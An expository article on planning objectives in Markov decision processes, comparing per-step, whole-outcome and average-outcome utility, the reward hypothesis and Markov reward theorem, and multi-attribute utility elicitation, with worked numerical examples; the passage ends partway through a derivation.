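# Multi-attribute utility and opportunity cost as planning objectives in Markov decision processes

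## Background: Markov decision processes, indifference curves and opportunity cost

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice, in which chance and the decision maker's actions together determine what happens next. Researchers use MDPs to plan how to control robots, lifts, power systems and water supplies, and how to treat patients. In the standard form, the decision maker receives a single number, called the reward, at each step, and the best plan has the highest expected total reward.

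A person may care about several things at once, such as time, money and safety. Decision theorists record how much of one the person would give up for a little more of another, and multi-attribute utility formalizes this idea. Economists add that the cost of a choice includes the best alternative the chooser gave up, as well as the price, and opportunity cost formalizes that. Either can be included in the objective of an MDP, but doing so changes what a planner has to compute and sometimes changes which plan is best.

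### Markov decision processes

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain the model with an office robot that fetches mail. The robot moves between five places, including a mailroom and its user's office. A *state* describes the system at one moment: where the robot is, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot is carrying any. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. The *actions* are to move one place clockwise or counterclockwise, stay put, pick up mail, or deliver it. The *transition probabilities*, $T(s,a,s')$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step whatever the robot does, and a less reliable robot might move successfully only nine times in ten.

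The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about these probabilities. Once the planner knows the present state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the forecast:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\dots)=\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The Markov assumption describes the model, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, and the real system need not satisfy it. If the robot's battery runs down with use, then history matters. The modeller can make the assumption hold again by adding the battery level to the state, but this increases the number of states.

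Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 in any state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 for every action except staying put. It starts in an empty mailroom (10), stays put while mail arrives, picks up the mail, moves twice and delivers it (10 again). The rewards total 20 and the four actions subtract 4, so the run is worth 16.

For processes with no natural end a plain sum can grow without limit, so planners usually multiply a reward received $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The total for a run, or *return*, is

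$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's second reward of 10, five steps in, counts for about 5.9. Discounting has two common justifications. Money received sooner can earn interest, and the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total for a machine that breaks down with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Neither justification fits every problem, and planners often omit the discount for tasks of known length.

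A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. Its value in state $s$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state onwards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the Bellman equation, which expresses this value in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

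$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

In words, the value of being here is the average, over what the policy may do and what chance may bring, of the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever one lands. For the best possible policy the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')\right].$$

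This equation does not depend on how the process reached $s$. A planner can ignore the past partly because of the Markov assumption, under which the probabilities of what happens after $s$ do not depend on what came before. It also matters that rewards are added together. Suppose that two continuations from $s$ are worth 7 and 5. A robot that has already collected 50 compares 57 with 55, and a robot that has collected 3 compares 10 with 8. The amount already collected cancels, so both robots should make the same choice. A planner can therefore assign one number to each state and work with those numbers alone.

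With 20 states and five actions, there are $5^{20}$ (about 95 trillion) policies that assign one action to each state, but a planner doesn't have to check them all. It can find the best values with one step left, use those to find the best values with two steps left, and continue until the values converge. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, call it a fundamental result of the theory that some policy choosing actions from the current state alone, without randomness, is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state.

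All of this assumes that the return is a sum of rewards. In the most general formulation that Boutilier and colleagues give, the decision maker assigns a value to each whole history, and additivity is an extra assumption that makes the problem manageable. That assumption can fail in their own robot example. A user may want the laboratory tidy as soon as possible after nine o'clock, or may object to mail that sits for more than ten minutes, and a sum of rewards over the 20 states cannot express either preference. The modeller can restore the sum by adding the clock time and the age of the mail to the state, but this again makes the model larger.

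### Indifference curves and opportunity cost

An *attribute* is one of the separate things that matter about an outcome. *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a worker named Karim who cares about two attributes, free time and money to spend. Karim has 15 hours of free time a day and €540. Asked how much he would give up for a sixteenth hour, he says at most €94, so he likes 16 hours with €446 exactly as much as what he has now. More questions of this kind produce a list of combinations between which he is indifferent.

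| Free time (hours a day) | Money to spend (€) | Would give up for one more hour (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 540 | 94 |
| 16 | 446 | 70 |
| 17 | 376 | 53 |
| 18 | 323 | 41 |
| 19 | 282 | 32 |
| 20 | 250 | |

These points form an *indifference curve* when joined on a graph. The absolute value of its slope is the *marginal rate of substitution*, the amount of one attribute the person would give up for a little more of the other. Karim's rate falls from €94 to €32 as he has more free time and less money, so his curve becomes flatter.

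If a utility function $u(x,y)$ represents the person's tastes, the rate follows from it. *Marginal utility* is the additional utility that one more unit of a good brings, in the definition of CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game*; for small changes it is the partial derivative, $u_x$ or $u_y$. Moving along an indifference curve leaves utility unchanged, so $u_x\,dx+u_y\,dy=0$, and therefore

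$$\text{MRS}=-\frac{dy}{dx}=\frac{u_x}{u_y}.$$

For a weighted sum, $u=w_1x+w_2y$, the rate is $w_1/w_2$ everywhere and the indifference curves are straight lines. A person with this utility would trade an hour for the same amount of money no matter how little money they had left. For the product, $u=xy$, the rate is $y/x$, which changes with what the person already has. At (4,4) one unit of $x$ is worth one unit of $y$, while at (9,1) it is worth only a ninth of a unit. Karim's answers resemble the product far more than the sum.

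Opportunity cost starts from what is available and on what terms. LOUIS's textbook chapter *Choice in a World of Scarcity* describes Alphonso, who has 10 dollars a week for burgers at 2 dollars and bus tickets at 50 cents. The opportunity cost of each burger is the four bus tickets he could have bought instead, and it would be the same if he disliked burgers. In general, the *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Only the best one counts, since a person who stays in for the evening could have gone to a concert or a dinner, but not both. A choice can have an opportunity cost even if it involves no spending. If Karim takes an hour of free time, the opportunity cost is the pay he could have earned in that hour.

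Alphonso's best choice depends on both his tastes, which determine his marginal rate of substitution, and his circumstances, which determine the opportunity cost. If he would willingly give up six tickets for another burger, and buying it means giving up only four, he should buy it. If he would give up only two, he already has too many burgers. He can do no better when his marginal rate of substitution equals the opportunity cost, provided he is buying some of each and can adjust the amounts finely enough.

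### Three places to apply a utility function

To bring attributes into an MDP, the modeller replaces the single reward with a *reward vector*, a list with one entry for each attribute. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir whose operators want to generate power, supply irrigation water and avoid floods. States, actions and transition probabilities stay as they were. The return becomes a vector too,

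$$\mathbf{G}=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t,$$

and so does the value of a policy. That already costs something. Any two numbers have an order, but two vectors may not. One way of running the dam may produce more power and another fewer floods, and the vectors alone do not settle which is better.

A utility function $u$ can make reward vectors comparable by turning each one into a number. It can be applied to the reward vector at each step, to the total for each run, or to the average over all possible runs. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) set out the three resulting objectives side by side in *It's a matter of timescale*.

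| Objective | Formula | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step utility | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t u(\mathbf{r}_t)\right]$ | Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) |
| Whole-outcome utility | $\mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right]$ | Expected scalarised return (ESR) |
| Average-outcome utility | $u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right)$ | Scalarised expected return (SER) |

Each type of utility suits different situations. Per-step utility suits a car that hits obstacles, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a single impact, and a series of gentle bumps never adds up to one violent crash. A patient who will go through a course of treatment once has reason to care about whole-outcome utility, since the patient will never experience the average result across many patients. Average-outcome utility makes sense for a company that edits many videos on its servers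 every day, because its actual power use and delay are close to the averages.

The setting does not always determine which timescale matters. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter who makes the same journey every day may want to balance cost against comfort over the months, or may want every trip to be tolerable. The best policy can differ between these cases even though the roads and fares, and possibly the utility function, are the same. Mertens and colleagues describe a workplace with toxic substances where all three timescales matter together, because a large dose in one day, the total over a month and the long-run average each cause a different kind of harm.

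With a weighted sum the choice makes no difference. Put $u(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\sum_t\gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t\right]=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\mathbf{r}_t\right].$$

The left-hand expression is per-step utility, the middle one whole-outcome utility, and the right-hand one average-outcome utility. The first equality holds because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding gives the same result as adding them and then weighting. The second holds because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. The problem is also now an ordinary MDP with the single reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_t$, so the Bellman equation applies unchanged. Neither equality holds in general when the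 utility function is curved.

### Three actions, three answers

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning policies from recorded data, uses an example small enough to solve by hand. A run has two steps. The first gives a reward of (0,0), and at the second the decision maker picks one of three actions, with rewards of (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9). There is no discounting, and utility is $\log x+\log y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the totals of the two reward components. Since this equals $\log(xy)$, one can work with the product $xy$ and take logarithms at the end.

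Under a weighted sum with equal weights of one half, the first and third actions score 5, as does any random mixture of them, and the second scores 4. More generally, if the first attribute has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, one of those two actions scores $1+8w$ and the other $9-8w$. The larger of these scores is always at least 5, while (4,4) scores 4 for every $w$. So no choice of weights will make a planner that maximises a weighted sum choose (4,4), even for a person whose favourite outcome is (4,4).

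Whole-outcome utility assigns each action the product of its own totals, which gives 9, 16 and 9, so the second action is best. Choosing between actions at random cannot improve on this, because the expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of these values.

Under average-outcome utility a coin does help. If the decision maker takes the three actions with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the objective is

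$$(9p_1+4p_2+p_3)(p_1+4p_2+9p_3).$$

The two brackets add up to $10p_1+8p_2+10p_3$, which is at most 10, and two positive numbers whose sum is at most 10 have a product of at most 25. The product is 25 only when both brackets equal 5, which requires $p_2=0$ and $p_1=p_3=\tfrac12$. The best policy is therefore an even mixture of the first and third actions, with average totals of (5,5).

| Objective | Best choice | Average totals | Score |
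|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | First or third action, or any mixture | (9,1), (1,9) or between | 5 |
| Whole-outcome utility | Second action | (4,4) | 16 |
| Average-outcome utility | Even mixture of first and third | (5,5) | 25 |

These answers agree with the paper's appendix, where Kim and colleagues report the last two as log 16 and log 25. The 25 comes from the mixture's average outcome, (5,5), but every run under the mixture ends at (9,1) or (1,9), with a product of 9. A person who lives through only one run would therefore do better with the second action. An operator who repeats the process a thousand times and cares about the accumulated totals would do better with the mixture, in both attributes.

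The mixture reflects a more general result. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a theorem for processes judged by long-run average costs. If the scoring function always improves when one cost falls and the others stay the same, an optimal policy is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. The geometry is the same here. The achievable average totals fill a triangle with corners at (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), and the best point lies on the edge between two of the corners.

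The product and the sum of logarithms have the same indifference curves, so they rank sure outcomes identically, and they also rank policies identically under average-outcome utility. But they can rank gambles differently under expected utility, so indifference curves alone do not determine what a person should do under risk. For example, compare an even chance of (1,1) or (9,9) with a certain (6,6). The gamble has the higher expected product (41 against 36), but the certain outcome has the higher expected sum of logarithms (log 36 against log 9). The two functions agree on the three actions because each action has a certain result.

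Kim and colleagues show what happens to the Bellman equation by changing the first step's reward in the example from (0,0) to (2,0) and leaving the second step unchanged. The totals become (11,1), (6,4) and (3,9), with products 11, 24 and 27, so whole-outcome utility now favours the third action. The decision maker is in the same state with the same three rewards available, but the best action has changed because of a reward already received. That earlier reward no longer cancels when the actions are compared, so correct planning requires an *augmented state* that includes the totals accumulated so far.

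In this version, the same utility function produces three different policies, depending on where it is applied. The product for the first step is 2 × 0 = 0, so per-step utility still adds 9, 16 or 9, and the second action still scores highest. (Logarithms would not work here, since the logarithm of zero is not finite.) Taking the first action with probability 3/8 and the third with probability 5/8 maximises average-outcome utility, giving average totals of (6,6) and a score of 36.

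### The question in dispute

Researchers in this literature accept that people care about several things at once, but disagree about whether to combine those concerns into a single reward before planning. One position, which Roijers and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", is that a single reward per step can capture whatever anyone means by a goal. On that view, designers should settle the trade-offs when they design the reward. Hayes and colleagues reply that this leaves engineers guessing at weights on behalf of the people who have to live with the result, and that some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards.

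Attitudes to risk are another source of doubt. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) objects that planners who maximise expected total reward often neglect these attitudes, even where huge sums or human lives are at stake. Some researchers have built the richer description into the planner itself. Boutilier and colleagues cite a multi-attribute utility model by Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks that covers partly achieved goals, resources used and deadlines. But there is a strong practical argument for the single reward, because the objective remains a sum, which allows the planner to use the Bellman equation and a policy that needs no memory. Should a planner maximise one additive reward, with every trade-off settled in advance, or should its objective include indifference curves and opportunity costs directly, even when that makes the best plan much harder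 to find?

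## The view that one reward number per step is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards, each a single number. Someone who accepts it can still care about time, money and safety, but the planner does not need reward vectors or indifference curves.

Part of the case is practical. Designers have rewarded a walking robot for forward motion, penalized a robot in a maze one point for every step until it escapes, and given a cleaning robot one point for each can it collects. In each case the designer specifies a result and leaves the method to the planner, and the same algorithms work. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that much of the history of rewards has to do with this convenience and little to do with how many goals rewards can express. Csaba Szepesvári,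 in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), reads the hypothesis as advice that researchers will make the fastest progress by concentrating on problems with one objective. That advice could be sound even if a single reward cannot express some goals.

There is also a short argument that one reward number per step can express every goal. Suppose the goal is to follow a particular policy that picks a single action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for any other makes that policy the best one. But the designer has to know the policy already, so there is nothing left to plan. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection to defining goals by behaviour in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Both papers start instead from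 a person's preferences over outcomes and work out which preferences a reward can represent.

### Four axioms and a utility function

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between *lotteries* amount to maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each.

*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no view about how the apple and the banana compare violates completeness, because having no view is different from being equally happy with either. *Transitivity* means that a person who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.

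*Independence* concerns mixtures, such as two coins with the same bias that both pay chocolate on tails. On heads, one pays the apple and the other pays the banana. A person who prefers the apple to the banana should prefer the coin that pays the apple, whatever the bias. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed heads, the person would rather have the apple. *Continuity* requires some bias at which the person is indifferent between getting the banana for sure and tossing a coin that pays the apple on heads and the chocolate on tails.

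The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents them by its expected value:

$$A\succsim B\iff u(A)\ge u(B),\qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(h_i).$$

Here $A\succsim B$ means that lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$, and $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $h_i$. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. One can build the utility function by finding lotteries that the person considers exactly as good as each outcome. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a 70 per cent chance of the apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana's utility is 0.7. The person therefore prefers the banana to a fair coin flip between apple and chocolate, which has a utility of 0.5. One could not infer this preference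 from a ranking of the three foods alone.

Psychologists including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found that people's choices often depart from this model. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. This reply is fair when people make mistakes they would correct on reflection, but it is weaker against someone who rejects one of the axioms on purpose.

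### A reward that depends on the whole history

In an MDP the outcome is a *history*, the full record of what the decision maker observed and did. Any preferences that satisfy the four axioms assign each history $h$ a utility. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a further step $t$ as the change in utility when that step joins the end of the history:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

Adding these rewards over a run cancels the intermediate utilities, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty history. The empty history's utility is the same for every run, so maximising the expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility, and the reward hypothesis follows directly.

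In the two-step example where utility is the product of two totals, choosing (4,4) at the second step yields a reward of 24 if the first step gave (2,0), but only 16 if it gave (0,0).

This is also why the construction has little practical use. Nobody can compute the reward from the current state alone, and a person or machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it at all. Listing the rewards in advance is no easier, because the office robot has five actions at each step and so nearly ten million possible sequences of ten actions. A planner needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the four axioms don't guarantee that one exists.

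### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Write $t\cdot A$ for step $t$ followed by a history drawn from lottery $A$. The idea is that putting the same step in front of two lotteries may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends on the step alone:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big].$$

An axiom about preferences should not mention utilities. So they move the negative terms across and divide by $1+\gamma(t)$, which turns the coefficients into probabilities. The result is *temporal γ-indifference*. For every step $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

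$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means that the person is indifferent.

Suppose $\gamma(t)=1$, so that each side is a fair coin toss, and let $A$ be a holiday, $B$ a quiet weekend and $t$ a day's work. One toss gives either work followed by the holiday, or the weekend straight away. The other gives either work followed by the weekend, or the holiday straight away. The chances of work, holiday and weekend are the same in both tosses, which differ only in whether the holiday or the weekend has to wait. The person must be indifferent between them, but an impatient person would rather delay the weekend. A factor below 1 allows for this by changing the odds. With $\gamma(t)=0.9$, the branch that begins with work has probability 10/19 on each side, so the chance of the holiday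 is 10/19 when it comes after work and 9/19 when it comes straight away.

The *Markov reward theorem* is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a factor $\gamma(t)$ for each step such that

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where the empty history has utility zero and the expected value of $u$ ranks lotteries as the person does. Most of the proof is short. Define the reward of a step as the utility of the history that consists of that step alone. Then put $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$ in the equation for differences above, and the formula drops out. Conversely, the formula makes $u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)$ equal to $r(t)$ whatever $A$ is, and the fifth axiom follows from that.

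Repeated use of the formula gives $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)+\dots$, a discounted sum whose discount factor can vary from step to step. If the factor is constant and below 1, this is the ordinary discounted return. A factor of zero at the end of a task removes all later rewards from the sum, which suits *episodic* problems, where each task starts afresh.

If the factor is always 1, the sum may grow without limit. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare policies by whether one's expected total eventually reaches the other's and never falls behind again. A policy that earns 3 at every step ranks above one that earns 2 at every step plus a bonus of 100 at the start, because it is ahead from step 101 onwards. They prove that a policy with a higher long-run average always ranks higher, so the theorem also covers average reward.

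The person's preferences fix the factor, and fix the reward except for its unit, so the planner cannot choose among these forms for convenience. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for finding both. It sorts all one-step histories and all histories made of the same step taken twice, and measures each against the best and the worst by its break-even probability. Since $u(t\cdot t)=r(t)+\gamma(t)r(t)$, the factor is $u(t\cdot t)/u(t)-1$. A step worth exactly zero has to be paired with a different step, because the formula would divide by zero. For the office robot, the person has to rank about 200 histories rather than millions, including some that could never happen, such as walking out of the mailroom twice in a row without going back in.

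*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, but neither affirms nor rejects it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the matter "axiomatically settled" in this sense. David Abel helped to prove the theorem that states these conditions, yet in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn policies from rewards. They add that the theorem assumes that preferring one policy to another means preferring its outcomes at every horizon beyond some point. They find this assumption natural but call it one choice among others.

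### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar formula by a different route. They consider only runs that the process allows, and add axioms to the original four one at a time. *Memorylessness* means that a person who compares two continuations from the same state can ignore how they got there. If $\tau$ is any run that ends in the state, and $L$ and $M$ are lotteries over what happens next,

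$$\tau\cdot L\succsim\tau\cdot M\iff L\succsim M.$$

Representing preferences of this kind requires two numbers per step, a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on everything that follows. If every policy has a well-defined value, then some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

The ordinary sum, in which every multiplier is 1, requires the stronger axiom of *additivity*. Under this axiom, changing the past must not change the ranking, even when the comparison is part of a larger gamble. Suppose one gamble gives $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise some lottery $N$, while another gives $M$ with probability $p$ and otherwise some lottery $K$. If $L$ and $M$ both follow the run $\tau_1$, the person's ranking of the two gambles must stay the same when any other run $\tau_2$ that ends in the same state replaces $\tau_1$.

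A small example shows that memorylessness can hold while additivity fails. Suppose continuation $L$ is worth 4 more than $M$. The gap is still 4 after a step with a multiplier of 1, and it shrinks to 2 after a step with a multiplier of one half. $L$ is better either way, so memorylessness holds. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the decision maker reaches this point at all, and choosing $L$ means accepting something worth 3 less if the coin lands the other way. Choosing $L$ is worthwhile when the multiplier is 1, because the possible gain of 4 exceeds the possible loss of 3, but not when the multiplier is one half, because the possible gain is then only 2. Additivity fails because the better choice depends on the earlier step.

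They go one axiom further, to *path-obliviousness*, for tasks in which only the result matters. Chess is like this and gymnastics is not.

| Axioms | Utility of a run | What the designer specifies |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | Any function of the history | One number per history |
| With memorylessness | $r(t)+m(t)\,u(\text{rest})$ | Two numbers per step |
| With additivity | Sum of $r(t)$ | One number per step |
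| With path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{end})-\phi(\text{start})$ | One number per state |

The two papers are consistent. Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity when every factor equals 1, and to memorylessness when the factor can be any positive number. A factor of zero breaks memorylessness because nothing after that step matters. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends partly on what counts as a sum. Bowling and colleagues accept a sum with variable discounts, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mean a plain sum and conclude that memoryless preferences may need the multiplier as well as the reward. Some preferences violate even memorylessness, the weaker axiom, for instance when the appeal of an action depends on what the person does elsewhere.

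### Several attributes in one reward

Bowling and colleagues consider a driverless taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A designer who believes in the single reward would begin with exchange rates. Suppose two minutes' delay is an acceptable price for saving a kilowatt-hour, and one minute's delay is an acceptable price for lowering the chance of a minor collision by 1 in 10,000. Counted in minutes, the reward is then

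$$r=-(\text{minutes})-2\,(\text{kilowatt-hours})-10{,}000\,(\text{collisions}),$$

and an ordinary planner can do the rest.

Exchange rates often change along the way. A passenger with a flight to catch may hardly notice the first ten minutes of delay but care a great deal about the next ten. The planner can handle this by adding the delay so far to the state and penalizing each minute at the current rate. The same method works for any utility function of the undiscounted totals. If the state includes totals $(x,y)$ and utility is their product, the reward for a step that adds $(a,b)$ is $(x+a)(y+b)-xy$. After (2,0), choosing (4,4) gives a reward of 24, as before. This is the same change-in-utility reward, but the planner now has to remember only two totals instead of the whole history. A single reward per step can therefore represent curved indifference curves if the state is enlarged to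 include the totals.

A single reward per step cannot represent average-outcome utility. In the example with rewards of (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), the first and third actions each score 9, so the decision maker is indifferent between them. By independence, an even mixture of the two should be exactly as good as either, but it scores 25. Using a larger state does not help, because rewards on a larger state still add up to an expected utility. For the company that repeats the same process a thousand times, a defender of the single reward can treat the thousand runs as one long history and keep the accumulated totals in the state.

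Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's 2022 proof that vector rewards can express strictly more preferences in MDPs than single rewards can. They reply that each of the additional preferences violates at least one axiom. Some researchers accept such violations, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for strictly ranked goals, which violate continuity.

### Constraints and risk

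In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on the expected total of another. Bowling and colleagues give a two-step example with actions L and R, in which the second reward must not be negative on average. Any lottery that meets this limit ranks above any that breaks it.

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
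| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even lottery between RL and RR has expected totals of (0.5, 0), which meets the limit. LL has (1, −1), which does not, so the lottery is better. Mixing each of them half and half with RR changes the lottery's totals to (0.25, 0.5) and LL's to (0.5, 0). Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with LL has more base reward, so the preference reverses and independence fails.

Continuity fails too. An even lottery between LR and RR has totals of (0, 0) and ranks between the (0.5, 0) lottery and LL. But mixing even a tiny chance of LL into the (0.5, 0) lottery breaks the limit, so there is no break-even point. (The paper names RR as the worst option here, but RR meets the limit, and the argument needs LL.)

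Bowling and colleagues blame the constraint. In an appendix they propose *sequential consistency*, which requires the best way to continue from a point to be the same whether reaching that point is possible or certain. Suppose a fair coin gives RR on heads, and on tails the decision maker chooses between LL and the (0.5, 0) lottery. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose LL on tails, because the good result on heads offsets it. Once the coin has landed tails, a decision maker who applies the constraint afresh must reject LL. It seems odd to excuse a dangerous trip because a coin might have landed differently. For a fleet operator with a cap on average emissions, however, good results do offset bad ones, since some of its taxis get heads and others get tails.

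Replacing the limit with a fixed weight on the second reward does not work in general either. In one of Szepesvári's examples, a decision maker who starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the base reward and loses 1 of the second. Starting on the right earns 1 of each. The chance of starting on the left is 0.75, and only the immediate reward counts. The best policy within the limit moves right from the left a third of the time. If the second reward's weight relative to the base reward is above 1, the decision maker never moves, and if it is below 1, the decision maker always moves. At a weight of exactly 1, every policy ties, so the combined reward cannot single out the right one.

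Bowling and colleagues model risk with an objective that subtracts a penalty for variance from the expected total reward. In their example, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the decision maker then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better once the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance. No Markov reward on the original states can make this the only optimal policy, because the choice depends on the first reward. They trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and recommend adding the earlier reward to the state.

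That recovers the best policy in this example but not the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also breaks independence. With a penalty of 4, a certain 2 beats a certain 1, but an even chance of 2 or nothing scores −3, which is worse than the −0.5 for an even chance of 1 or nothing. The objective also makes a decision maker who has already received 1 turn down another 1 that carries no risk, which is a strange kind of caution. Someone who dislikes risk but always prefers more to less can use a utility function that flattens as the total grows. This satisfies all four of the original axioms, and the planner only needs to keep the running total in the state.

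## Multi-attribute utility functions and how they are measured

The designer of the driverless taxi started from exchange rates between minutes, kilowatt-hours and collisions. Somebody has to supply those rates, or a curve if the rates vary. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a method for eliciting them in the early 1970s, along with much of the theory of when it works. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* sets out to show how a confused decision maker can "systematically probe his true feelings" about such trade-offs. The method breaks one question that nobody can answer (what is your utility for every combination of six attributes?) into many small ones. Whether the answers can be combined into one utility function depends on how a person's preferences for one attribute vary with the others.

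### Value under certainty and utility under risk

A *value function* $v$ ranks outcomes that are certain. It assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers, and only the order of the numbers matters. A von Neumann–Morgenstern *utility function* $u$ also ranks gambles, so it is a special case of a value function.

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how a researcher named Roche asked nine people who ran a small school district about budgets for English, science, mathematics and social studies. The attributes were the percentages of pupils who reached grade level in each subject. The nine people's trade-offs between any two subjects did not depend on results in the other two, so Roche could give each subject a score and add the scores. The total ranks budgets correctly when their effects are certain, but Keeney warns that it may not when the effects are uncertain.

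### Independence conditions

Consider someone choosing between jobs who cares about monthly pay, free days and the length of the commute.

Pay and free days are *preferentially independent* of the commute if the trade-offs between them do not depend on how long the commute is. The analyst might ask: "With a 20-minute commute, you would give up €300 a month for two more free days. Would you give up the same amount if the commute took 90 minutes?" Someone may well say no if the long commute leaves them short of time.

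Pay is *utility independent* of the other attributes if preferences between gambles on pay alone do not depend on the levels of the others. An analyst can test this by asking, "With four free days a month, you are indifferent between €3,000 for certain and an even chance of €2,000 or €5,000. Would you still be indifferent if you had ten free days?" The condition can hold in one direction only. For example, a person's free time may not affect their attitude to gambles on pay, even though their pay affects their attitude to gambles on free time.

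*Additive independence* means that preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, taken separately. To test it, the analyst asks someone to compare two coin flips. The first gives high pay and many free days on heads, and low pay and few free days on tails. The second gives high pay and few free days on heads, and low pay and many free days on tails. Both offer an even chance of high pay and an even chance of many free days, so someone whose preferences are additively independent must be indifferent between them. This is the strongest of the three conditions, since it implies the other two.

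### The additive and multiplicative forms

Let $u_1$ be the utility of pay alone and $u_2$ the utility of free days alone, each scaled from 0 at the worst level considered to 1 at the best. Let $U$ be the utility of the combination, scaled the same way.

Indifference between the two coins means that their expected utilities are equal. Write $x$ and $y$ for the high levels and $x_0$ and $y_0$ for the worst ones. Doubling both sides gives

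$$U(x,y)+U(x_0,y_0)=U(x,y_0)+U(x_0,y).$$

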